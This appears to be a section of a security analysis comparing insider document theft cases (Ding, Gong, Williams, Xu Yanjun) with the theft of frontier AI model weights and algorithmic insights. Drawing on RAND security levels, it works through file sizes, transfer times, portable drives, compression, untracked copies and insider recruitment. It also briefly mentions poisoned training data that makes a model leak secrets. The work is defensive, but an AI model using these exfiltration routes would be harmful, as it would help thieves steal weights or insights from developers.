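Google had lost secrets to an employee before. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on its self-driving car project, later became an executive at Uber, an American rival. Prosecutors charged him with 33 counts of trade secret theft, and he pleaded guilty to one. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay about $756,000 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. The case had no connection to a foreign state. Engineers who change jobs have a motive to take documents wherever they go, and taking them to a Chinese company isn't by itself espionage.

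A dispute involving two American AI companies concerns frontier models more directly. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models to a personal device before leaving for a job at OpenAI. These are one side's claims in a civil suit, and the alleged beneficiary was again a commercial rival.

A case from February 2026 involves a foreign country more directly. Federal prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing trade secrets about processor security from Google and other companies and sending some of them to Iran. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants moved files through a messaging service and later photographed computer screens. Photographing a screen leaves no record of a file transfer, so it would be harder to detect than Ding's uploads. The charges were for trade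 secret theft, not economic espionage, and they too are allegations.

Chenguang Gong, an engineer in the defence industry in the Los Angeles area, transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer. The files included trade secrets about technology for detecting missile launches and helping fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the Justice Department. That is nearly four times Ding's sentence. Gong took almost three times as many files as Ding, but the technology's military use probably affected his sentence more than the number of files.

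Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for an American defence contractor, stole much less by volume. Between 2022 and 2025 he took eight "zero-day exploits", tools for breaking into software through flaws that nobody has fixed yet. He sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that openly resells such tools to customers including the Russian government, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026).

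The Williams case is a more alarming precedent for state theft than the Ding case. Ding took 1,255 documents and, as far as anyone has shown, delivered none of them. Williams took eight items, each valuable by itself, and sold them to a company that supplies a hostile government. A finished model is like an exploit in that a buyer can use it without the thief's help. But an exploit is a small piece of software, so Williams did not have to get several terabytes of data out of the building, as someone stealing a frontier model might.

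## How taking weights differs from copying documents

A frontier model's weights are a computer file, and someone with access could copy it as Ding copied Google's documents. But the file is enormous, and hardly anyone needs to open it. These differences matter for the fourth step of the argument from employee theft to state theft, that a company guards its weights no better than it guarded the stolen documents.

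### The size of a model

The storage that a model needs depends on how many learned numbers it has, which engineers call parameters, and on how much space each one takes up:

size = parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 2 trillion parameters would take up 4 terabytes. The parameter count is illustrative, because the companies behind the leading closed models rarely publish how large those models are.

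Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide a real file size for comparison. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes as the largest open-weight release up to then. Its model card (Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*) lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format. Four bits are half a byte, so the weights should come to about 1.4 terabytes. The actual download was 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), probably because some parts use more than four bits per parameter. At two bytes per parameter, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes.

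By Moonshot's own figures, K3 came close to the best closed models of that month on many tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 93.5%, against 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Models of similar ability can differ a lot in size, so the closed models' sizes can't be worked out from these scores. But a few terabytes is a reasonable guess, and RAND's 2024 report also put frontier models in the terabytes. Mistral Large 4 is smaller, with 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). It would take up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or half a terabyte at four bits.

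Ding's roughly 14,000 pages of documents would come to 1.4 gigabytes at 100 kilobytes per page, which is high for plain text but plausible for a page with a diagram or screenshot. The illustrative 4-terabyte model is nearly 2,900 times as large.

Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reported more than 14,000 files, while other accounts give that figure in pages. "Files" is probably a mistake, but the comparison would hold even if it were correct. At 11 pages per file, roughly the average for the 1,255 documents in the government's count, 14,000 files would total about 15 gigabytes, less than 0.5% of 4 terabytes.

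### How long the copying would take

The time needed to send a file over a network is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

transfer time = size ÷ rate

There are eight bits in a byte, so 4 terabytes is 32 trillion bits. Sending them at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 32,000 seconds, or about 9 hours. At 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of that speed, it takes about 37 days.

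| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 pages at 100 kilobytes each (illustrative) | 1.4 gigabytes | 11 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Kimi K3 as released | 1.56 terabytes | 3.5 hours | 14 days |
| A model with 2 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each (illustrative) | 4 terabytes | 9 hours | 37 days |

These times assume that the connection runs at full speed without interruption and that nobody notices.

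The faster speed is ordinary for a business, and companies routinely move files of this size. Moonshot published K3's weights on 26 July. Willison noted that by the next day seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to them. Some of them may have had the weights early, but a few terabytes are clearly no great obstacle to someone allowed to download them.

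File size matters because a thief has to avoid attention. Ding uploaded his documents over a little less than a year, averaging around 4 megabytes a day, assuming 100 kilobytes a page. At that pace, he would have needed about 2,700 years to upload 4 terabytes. Someone sending data at a steady 10 megabits per second would move 108 gigabytes a day, more than 25,000 times Ding's average.

Google's failure to notice Ding's uploads for so long is therefore weak evidence that it would have missed the theft of a model. Still, a model's size alone doesn't protect it. If nobody watched or limited the outgoing traffic, a thief with as much time as Ding had could send the whole model several times over, even at the slower speed. A cap on outgoing data would prevent this only if it covered the route the thief took.

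### The servers-only rule

Ding could open trade secrets on his work laptop without breaking any rule.

RAND's SL2 benchmark, by contrast, requires a company to store weights only on servers with built-in encryption and access control, never on local devices such as laptops. Employees may not copy the weights into an ordinary file on an ordinary file system. Anyone who works with the weights must use the company's internal network or a secure connection to it, and the company must log each interaction in a record that nobody can edit.

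SL1 has no such rule. It relies on employees to keep sensitive data on the organisation's own devices and cloud accounts. A work laptop would qualify, so a company at SL1 might keep its weights in much the same places as its design documents.

The rule matters because people take their laptops home and sometimes abroad, as Ding did. If a laptop held the weights, a thief could copy them in a hotel room over a connection the company doesn't control. Keeping the weights on servers also gives the company fewer places to watch. RAND considers this centralisation critical because many other security measures depend on it.

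There is little public evidence on whether companies follow the rule. Some comes from *Security*, a talk by Thiergart (2025) on protecting data centres and model weights. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level. She said in May 2025 that researchers still sometimes had weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to move them entirely into data centres. She also estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and that some were well below it.

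She stressed that the companies had not said any of this publicly. She based her estimate on her own dealings with them, and it is now a year and a half old. It roughly matches Dean's December 2024 judgement that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2. But both were outsiders' estimates of a company's overall level, and a company could be close to SL2 on most measures and still have a few researchers with weights on their laptops.

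Another reason to think that laptops seldom hold the largest models is that many don't have 1.56 terabytes of storage, and none could run K3 at a useful speed. Hugging Face's page for Dell customers lists a server with Nvidia's B300 chips as the compatible machine. Thiergart may well have had in mind the weights of smaller or older models. A company could still be careless with those, and some might be worth stealing.

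In the same talk, Thiergart cited Ding's theft as an example of poor security. Her remark about laptops is vague and second-hand, but it is better evidence of the risk to weights than Ding's theft is, because it is about weights.

### Who can open the file

Dean's estimate that around 1,000 people have access to weights is the best available figure. That is still a lot, but it is less than one per cent of the 160,000 who, according to Ding's lawyers, could open many of the documents he took.

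RAND would make the group smaller again. SL2 lets the whole relevant development team have access. At SL3 the benchmark limits the number of people according to what they can do:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a cap on how much data they get back
- 50 may work with the weights directly, on a network cut off from the outside world
- 20 may make copies

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about limiting access to weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company aggressively cuts the number of authorised people, perhaps to a few dozen or fewer. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

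The number of people with access to weights matters a great deal if a state is trying to recruit one of them. If Dean's guess of a 0.5% rate of leakers also held for this group, 1,000 people would almost certainly include at least one spy, while the chance would be about 40% for 100 people and about 10% for 20. The rate is only a guess, but the chance would fall steeply with group size at any similar rate.

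A more basic difference is that people have to read a document to use it, and anyone who can read it can usually copy it. Nobody reads weights, and Brundage argues that most employees can use a model without holding a copy. RAND describes interfaces that would even let researchers train a model further without giving them the file. But a poorly designed interface could leak the whole model a little at a time.

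A company that wants its engineers to know a chip design has no equivalent option. It can limit who sees the design, label it and record who opens it, but the engineers who need it will still have the design itself. Google may have given far too many people access, but even if it hadn't, Ding would have been hard to stop because he needed at least some of this material for his job.

### Taking part of a model

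A single design document can be valuable without the others. If the company had caught Ding at the end of July 2022, when he had uploaded about half of the trade secrets, he would still have had full descriptions of some of Google's systems.

Half of a model's weights probably have much less than half the value of the full set, because the parameters work together and most models produce nonsense if a large share of them is missing. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a partial copy is far less valuable than a full one. If this is right, a company that notices a 37-day theft on day 20 can still prevent most of the harm by cutting the connection. Stopping a document thief halfway protects only the documents that the thief hasn't yet taken.

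RAND is more cautious, because many frontier models use a design called a mixture of experts. Such a model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. K3 has 896 and uses 16 at a time, along with two that it always uses, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, less than 4%, are active at any moment. A thief couldn't take just that 4%, because the model switches to different experts from one word to the next. But a larger share might work, at least for some tasks. RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, but doubts that 1% would be of much use.

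Both views are assumptions rather than experimental results, and RAND warns that its assessment may change as the field develops. Even a quarter of the illustrative model would be 1 terabyte, about 700 times the size of Ding's documents. Sending it at the slower speed would take a little over nine days.

### Memory and photographs

An employee can take the most important point in a document without copying anything. Thiergart said an algorithmic secret can be just a couple of lines of code. An employee can photograph longer material on a screen, as prosecutors said happened in the Iran case.

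Neither method would work for weights. If a screen shows 5,000 characters and each represents a full byte of the file, which is a generous assumption, four terabytes would fill 800 million screens. A thief taking one photograph every five seconds, day and night, would need about 127 years. At the same pace, photographing 14,000 pages would take about 19 hours, which could be spread over a few weeks of lunch breaks.

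RAND relies on this difference in one of its SL3 options, which lets engineers work freely with the weights in a room with no network connection. The option assumes people can't carry much out in their heads or on paper. It also depends on keeping phones and storage devices out of the room, which RAND expects to become harder over time.

A thief also needs a model's architecture to run it. RAND notes that the architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and that more people need to know it than need the weights. Moonshot's summary of K3, for example, takes up about twenty lines and includes the number of layers, the number of experts and the size of the main components. Nobody could memorize any useful part of K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights, but an engineer could learn this summary in an evening. Rebuilding the software would require more detail than the summary gives.

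### Ways around the size of the file

So far the comparison makes weights look much harder to take than documents. It leaves out several things that help a thief.

A thief needs only one of a company's many copies of its weights. RAND lists five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the service customers use over the internet, and deployment at another organisation, which holds the weights outside the company's buildings and runs the model itself. Even the SL2 rule allows for untracked copies on the internal network, such as when a researcher copies the weights to another server to work with them. The company must either prevent copies that break its storage rules or search for them regularly. Starting at SL3, it must keep the weights in a few centrally managed places where researchers can't make their own copies.

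Each extra copy of the weights gives a thief another target. RAND warns that a thief could steal the weights from a less secure copy even if the company's security is otherwise comprehensive. This is probably the best reason to doubt that weights are safe at a company that has only taken them off its laptops. But each copy is terabytes in size, so having more copies doesn't make it easier to send one out unnoticed.

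Current research practices also complicate Brundage's argument. RAND found that many of them, including the use of popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, give the user full access to the weights. A company that wants to end this access has to rebuild its tools, which slows its researchers in the meantime. Competition makes that delay hard to accept, so some companies have probably put off the change.

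Researchers with broad access to model weights are in much the same position as Ding was. They can read the file, and their job gives them a reason to. This access removes one of the two main obstacles to stealing weights. The other is getting the file off the server and out of the company, which Ding did with documents using a notes app and a browser.

A thief could avoid the network by using a portable drive. A 4-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and would take just over an hour to fill at 1 gigabyte per second, so the 37 days in the table would not apply. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief isn't physically present and so can't use a USB drive, but that assumption may be wrong for an insider.

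To use a drive, however, the thief has to reach a machine that holds the weights or can fetch them, and that machine has to accept the drive. Researchers normally connect to the servers from an office and may never visit the data centre. A company at SL2 has guards there and admits only authorised people. The most useful insider for this kind of theft might be a technician who maintains the machines and has never read a design document. We can learn very little from Ding's case about how well companies screen and supervise these technicians, many of whom may work for a cloud provider.

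Finally, a thief may not have to send the full 4 terabytes. Developers already use smaller formats for ordinary purposes, as Moonshot did with K3, and the illustrative model would shrink to 1 terabyte at four bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could compress weights far more than developers normally do, which might cut the time to send them from months to days.

RAND had already advised companies to allow for this by treating a model as at least ten times smaller than it is. For the illustrative model that means 400 gigabytes, which would take under an hour to transfer at the faster speed and less than four days at the slower one. A company that was counting on a month to notice would have far less time. But 400 gigabytes is nearly 300 times the size of Ding's documents, and nobody could paste it into a notes app or photograph it.

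The gap between weights and documents could widen or narrow. In 2024 RAND expected frontier models to grow substantially, which would make them harder to send. It also warned that limits on outgoing data might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous enough to need protection.

### What the two kinds of theft have in common

Taking weights still resembles copying documents in some ways. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, as Ding did with Google's documents, so the company may not notice the theft. In both cases, an employee's ordinary access can get the thief past the outer defences, and the copying can look like normal work. Researchers move large files between servers every day, just as engineers take notes, so a model's size stands out only when someone moves it to a place where large files aren't normally kept.

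How far the rest of the comparison holds depends on how the company guards its weights. If any researcher can copy them to any machine, and nobody checks how much data leaves it, the fourth step of the argument is nearly true, and Ding's theft is a fair warning about the model as well as the chip designs. If the company instead keeps the weights in a few places, lets only 20 people copy them and has everyone else use the model through an interface, the step is false, even if engineers can still take every design document they are allowed to read. Judging by the public evidence as of 2025, most companies fall somewhere between these two cases.

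The argument from insider document theft applies best to what a thief would want along with the weights. The architecture, the software that runs the model and the training notes are all documents, code or things a person can remember. A thief could collect all of these the way Ding collected his files, but would still need to get the weights.

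## Why employee theft says more about algorithmic insights

A state that wants to build new models, and not just run a stolen one, may not need the weights at all. Algorithmic insights are often in a company's documents, so an employee who leaves with confidential technical files may already have what that state wants. The argument from employee theft is therefore stronger for algorithmic insights than for weights, because it doesn't depend on an assumption about how well the company guards its weights, which is the argument's weakest step.

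The likelihood ratio is also higher for insights. The made-up ratio for weights was only 1.29 because a company can protect its weights well and still lose documents often. A company that often loses documents can hardly be protecting its insights well. Suppose the probability of a document theft is 0.9 at a company that protects its insights poorly and 0.2 at one that protects them well. The ratio is then 4.5, and news of a theft raises a 50% belief in poor protection to about 82%. These numbers are also made up, and the 0.2 is reasonable only if the stolen documents are similar to the ones that contain the insights.

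### What counts as an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count a technique as an algorithmic insight only if it is novel and materially improves AI systems. Their definition covers practical implementations as well as ideas, so the code for a new training method counts along with the method. It excludes computing power, raw datasets and model weights. It also excludes public knowledge, unless a company has built it into its own implementation.

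They list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect (size, access, medium and observability) and two that affect how much a thief would want it (transferability and shelf life). Ding's documents can serve as a test case.

| Property | What it means | Ding's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information a thief has to take | About 14,000 pages |
| Access | How many people need the insight for their work | More than 160,000 people could open many of them, according to the defence |
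| Medium | Where the insight exists: documents, code, slides, memory | Pages on Google's internal website |
| Observability | Whether outsiders can work it out from the product | Probably low, though the defence said some of the information was in patents |
| Transferability | Whether it works with other models and hardware | Probably low for software written for Google's own chips, higher for software that runs GPUs |
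| Shelf life | How long it stays valuable | Probably limited, because Google keeps replacing its chips |

The documents were easy to take, but some of them may have been of little use outside Google.

Size matters most when comparing insights with weights. Some insights are large, such as a custom training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, is a compact idea, and experts at their workshop said a similar insight could leak through an overheard phone call or a party conversation. Such an insight has no natural "size defense", so a limit on outgoing data would not stop it from leaking.

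Ding's case is stronger evidence about the theft of algorithmic insights than about the theft of weights. He took 14,000 pages from Google over about a year without anyone noticing. Taking a single page that described a better way to train a model would have been much easier. Stealing weights, however, would mean taking thousands of times more data than he did.

### How RAND reached its findings

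The findings rest on a literature search and the judgement of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually. Most of the 20 worked in security, including three who specialised in human intelligence (spying through people). Only one specialised in AI research and one in AI safety. The group was therefore better qualified to judge how a secret might leak than how much a competitor would gain from it.

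Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes by which someone could steal an insight. They took 38 of these from RAND's report on weights and added six:

- former employees who take information with them
- elicitation, in which a spy draws secrets out of someone through seemingly innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside a building, for instance by photographing a whiteboard through a window
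- surveillance from inside, with hidden cameras or microphones
- shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen over their shoulder
- poisoned training data that causes a company's own model to leak secrets later

Four of the six amount to watching, listening or asking. They are new because nobody could steal several terabytes of weights that way.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give one example of the risk from former employees, which is Ding's case with his name left out. They describe a Chinese national who uploaded an American technology firm's information and left to start a company, and they cite the Justice Department's February 2025 press release on the new charges against Ding, *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal*. The weights report does not list former employees as a route to theft, presumably because people who leave a company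 lose access to its models but still remember how the company made them.

Ding is a slightly awkward example because he copied the files while he still worked at Google. Even so, these researchers chose his case to illustrate a route that they had left out of the weights report. That is a reasonable sign that security specialists see his case as an example of that route.

The experts thought that even an amateur attacker, RAND's lowest grade, could exploit former employees, exposed passwords or wrongly configured systems. These attacks succeed mainly because of the company's lapses, so they take little skill. If the experts are right, a state could almost certainly take insights this way, and one more theft by an employee adds little evidence. Someone already 90% sure that a company protected its insights poorly would become only about 98% sure, even with a likelihood ratio of 4.5.

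### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model immediately if they have enough computing power to run it, but its advantage may not last long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of benchmark results. On that measure, a thief who stole the best closed model would have about four months before anyone could download one as good.

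The American lead may last longer in dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But Axios took Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later as a sign that an American lead can shrink quickly.

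A thief can't run a stolen insight, but the best insights stay useful much longer than any model. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and developers still build on it. Most insights are worth far less, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some give an advantage for only weeks.

The pace of progress gives a rough idea of what a whole company's insights are worth. RAND's figure is that the computing power needed halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a gain of about 2.8 times per year (2^(12/8)).

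Newer estimates are mostly higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates roughly 3.5 times per year, and the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is about six. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of ten times per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. Ho also led the study behind the eight-month figure, which left out improvements made after a model's main training. The new guess includes them. Ho calls the evidence for all such estimates "pretty shoddy".

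If methods improve by a factor of g each year, catching up on a lag of m months is worth as much as multiplying the computing power used for training by:

gain = g^(m/12)

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If a developer's methods were that far out of date, stealing all the methods it lacked would be like multiplying its computing power by 1.8 at the old rate of progress, or by 3.8 at Ho's best guess. Ho's full range gives 1.5 to nearly ten times. The real gain might be smaller, because Chinese models probably trail partly for lack of chips, which would mean their makers' methods are less than seven months behind.

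Even 3.8 times would not make up for the difference in resources. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A state that could pool its companies' chips would have more computing power than either firm.

The same insight can also be worth more to a thief with more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that a modern transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM, an older type of language model, grew with the size of the training run. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued up to 10^23 operations, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient, but this extrapolates far beyond the experiments and could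 be badly wrong.

Techniques for improving a finished model are an exception. They can be cheap to apply, so a small team could steal one and use it on a model that anyone can download. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single them out as a possible national security concern for that reason. A thief who can't use an insight could also sell it to someone better equipped.

So a state with few chips would probably prefer weights, which let it use a frontier model without training one. A state with a strong AI industry has more reason to want insights. China is the obvious example, and the state that most writers on AI security worry about. Weights could become the more attractive target again if a stolen model could do AI research well enough to find new insights itself.

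### Were Ding's documents insights?

The most direct objection is that Ding took descriptions of chips and data centres, not instructions for training a better model. If companies keep their training recipes somewhere safer, his theft is only indirect evidence about recipes, as it is about weights.

The objection is partly right, because four of the seven categories of trade secrets in Ding's case concerned hardware. Hardware fits RAND's definition of insights poorly, since the definition treats computing power as separate. The other three categories concerned software, including programs that divide work among many chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' examples of insights include ways of spreading a training run across machines and of serving a finished model to many users at once. So at least some of what Ding took probably qualifies, although the two sides at his trial disagreed about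 how useful it was.

But far fewer people may have access to training recipes. Dean estimated that about 1,000 people did at the leading American company, compared with the 160,000 who could reportedly open many of Ding's documents, though Google has far more employees than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Dean's figure for weights was about the same. If both estimates are right, insights are easier to steal because each person with access can take one away in a notebook or in their head, not because more people have access. Ding's method would have worked as well for any of the 1,000 whose company let them read training recipes on a laptop and monitored copying as poorly as Google did.

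### Skill and failed experiments

Files also leave out much of what skilled engineers know. A training recipe may not record how its developers rescued a failing run, or which settings they changed by instinct. Ding had worked on Google's systems for years and had 1,255 of the company's documents, but Sinovation Ventures still wanted more detail from him before it could judge his supercomputer plan. A foreign laboratory with the same files but without Ding would presumably have had more trouble using them.

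Research spending partly supports this objection. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI, so copying other companies' ideas has not freed them from running their own tests. Even a developer that learned a method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while its competitors kept improving.

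Stolen documents could help a competitor more than ordinary copying, however, because they can include test results. A competitor can learn from a published model what worked, but usually not what failed. Ideas that look good in small tests often disappoint in large ones, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a survey that found that the largest advances historically took a great deal of computing power to develop and validate. A thief who stole the records of those tests would avoid much of the cost, and a write-up of ten failed experiments might save a competitor more money than the description of the one that succeeded.

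The objection about skill therefore gives good reason to doubt that files alone would let a weak laboratory catch up. It is much less convincing for a strong laboratory, whose engineers already have most of the skills and mainly need to know which ideas are worth trying.

### Publication, rediscovery and lawful hiring

Competitors often get insights without stealing them. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. When OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies followed within months. Epoch AI gives both examples and adds that ideas also spread through gossip and job changes.

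Kimi K3 may be another example. Some American observers suspected that Chinese developers were keeping up mainly through distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation played at most a relatively small part in K3, and that Moonshot built the model by scaling up known approaches with far fewer resources than its American rivals. A company that can do this has less need for stolen documents.

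Hiring is harder to stop than theft because it is legal. xAI sued Xuechen Li, the engineer accused of taking its files, and then sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching employees and encouraging them to steal secrets. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI for the second time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She ruled that asking new hires about their past work does not amount to encouraging theft, because otherwise employers could be liable whenever they asked a candidate about a previous job. Engineers who change companies can't lawfully take files or reveal trade secrets, but they inevitably bring some know-how with them.

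All of this limits the harm a theft can do. If a competitor would have discovered a method in six months anyway, stealing it saves them six months. But insights are no harder to steal as a result, so the inference from employee theft still holds. If anything, insights that already leak through gossip and hiring should be easy for a state to collect.

How much a theft matters then depends on how much competitors can learn from the product itself. OpenAI could not hide that o1 reasoned before answering, because customers could watch it do so, and competitors knew at once what to aim for. But a trick that makes training cheaper may be undetectable in the finished model. Competitors might not learn of it for years, if ever, unless someone publishes it, takes it to a new job or steals it. A spy would gain most from insights of this kind, and a company that can protect only a few of its secrets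 should probably start with them.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

An outsider has already stolen insights from a frontier AI company. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times reported the theft in July 2024, relying on two anonymous sources familiar with the incident. The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

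OpenAI's executives told employees about the theft at a meeting in April 2023 but did not announce it publicly, because the hacker had not taken any information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI. As far as they knew, the hacker was a private person who had no links to any foreign state, so they saw no danger to national security.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee at the time, then sent its board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him. He called the firing politically motivated. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to the firing and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

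This theft supports the argument about states better than Ding's does. Unlike Ding, the hacker apparently started from outside, as a state's hackers would, and took the kind of material they would want. If one private individual could do this from outside, a state service with a hundred specialists could very probably have reached the same target by the same route.

The evidence has gaps, though. Nobody has published what the hacker took, so it might have been a valuable training method or only casual discussion of one. OpenAI's executives believed that no state was involved, but the FBI did not investigate, so no public finding confirms this. If they were wrong, the case would be an example of state theft of insights, not just a sign that such theft was possible. The theft also happened almost four years ago, and OpenAI has had strong reasons to improve its security since then.

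The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. That fits the view that insights are easier to steal than weights, but we can't tell from the public account whether the hacker tried to reach those systems.

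## How an employee differs from a state service

The hacker who took secrets from OpenAI's messaging system had to break in first, while Ding already had a Google login. A state service normally starts outside, like the hacker. This complicates the third step of the argument from employee theft, that a state is more capable than an employee. A state has far more money, staff and equipment, but less access than the most junior engineer until it breaks in or recruits someone.

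### Where each has the advantage

| | Employee acting alone | State service |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | A login, a badge and a reason to open files | None |
| Skill | Knows the company's systems and which files matter, but may know little about stealing | Trained hackers and recruiters, who may not know what to ask for |
| Resources | A laptop and some savings | Up to $10 million for a standard operation, on RAND's scale |
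| Patience | Usually until the next job | Years |
| Secrecy | No accomplices to make mistakes, but no cover either | False names and front organisations, but more people who can give the operation away |
| Purpose | A job, money or a new company | Whatever the government wants |

A thief's purpose affects the chance of getting caught. Ding gave himself away by presenting his company to investors, but a state service that took the same files could keep them secret in a government laboratory. That Google eventually caught Ding is therefore little evidence that it would catch a state.

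The gap in hacking skill is probably narrowing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a British government estimate that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65 with an AI model. In July 2026 Kimi K3, which anyone can download, completed a different simulated attack once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten, although the testers had switched off some of their safeguards. Ding did no hacking, but an employee with his access could now get a good deal of help with it. So could a state, and it isn't obvious which gains more.

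### How a service gets an insider's position

RAND's public categories include four ways for a state service to get an employee's access: paying someone, coercing them, placing its own candidate in a job, or stealing an employee's login.

Payment is the most flexible way for a state to get an insider because it can start with something innocent, such as a lecture fee, and the recipient may not know who is paying. Coercion doesn't depend on greed, but it gives the victim a strong reason to go to the police. A placed candidate is loyal to the state from the start, but has to be good enough to get the job and then has to get access to something worth stealing.

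A state service that steals an employee's login doesn't have to rely on a recruit who might change sides. But the login gives access only to what that employee's account can open, while a recruited engineer can also carry a portable drive out of a data centre or explain a confusing file.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence threats to algorithmic insights as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. So a state's advantage is more likely to lie in how often it can try to get secrets out of people and in what else it can use alongside a recruit.

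Trying often has a cost, because anyone the service approaches may report it. Suppose that each approach has a probability p of producing a recruit and a probability q of producing a report to the company or the police, and that otherwise nothing happens. If the service keeps going until one or the other occurs, the chance that it gets a recruit first is:

P(recruit before report) = p ÷ (p + q)

If 5% of employees would accept an approach (p) and 10% would report it (q), both made-up values, the chance that someone accepts before anyone reports is about 33%. If only 1% would report it, the chance rises to 83%. A report may not end the operation, since the service can send a different officer under a different name. Still, the share of employees who report odd invitations may matter as much as the share who would take the money. Ding's case doesn't help estimate either number, because nobody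 has shown that a service approached him.

### The Xu Yanjun case

Xu Yanjun joined China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, in 2003. He rose to deputy division director in its Jiangsu province branch, where he was responsible for acquiring foreign aviation technology. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described his methods in detail when it upheld his conviction in *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024).

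Starting in 2013, Xu and his colleagues invited engineers from foreign aviation companies to give talks in China. They covered travel costs and paid the engineers extra afterward. Xu often called himself Qu Hui and claimed to work for a provincial science association. He generally chose people with connections to China, including employees of Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran.

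Xu lacked engineering knowledge, so he used Chinese aviation experts. They met him before a visit to learn which technology he wanted, talked to the guest, and afterwards judged what the information was worth and what to ask for next. While intelligence officers took guests to dinner, others hacked or copied the computers in the guests' hotel rooms, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

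Xu was after GE Aviation's composite jet engine fan, which no other company had been able to duplicate, according to the Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. In March 2017, someone claiming to run a Nanjing university's international office used LinkedIn to contact David Zheng, a GE engineer who specialised in the technology. Zheng agreed to give a talk but warned that he could not share GE's proprietary information. He didn't tell GE about the invitation, and before the trip he copied five of its export-controlled training documents to his own computer without permission. He met Xu in China and received $3,500 for the talk and his expenses.

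The FBI investigated the trip and interviewed Zheng that November. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. When Xu asked in January 2018 for system specifications and details of the design process, he received a two-page document sent with GE's cooperation. Xu then asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work computer, and later asked Zheng to bring the computer to Europe, with the files also copied to a portable drive.

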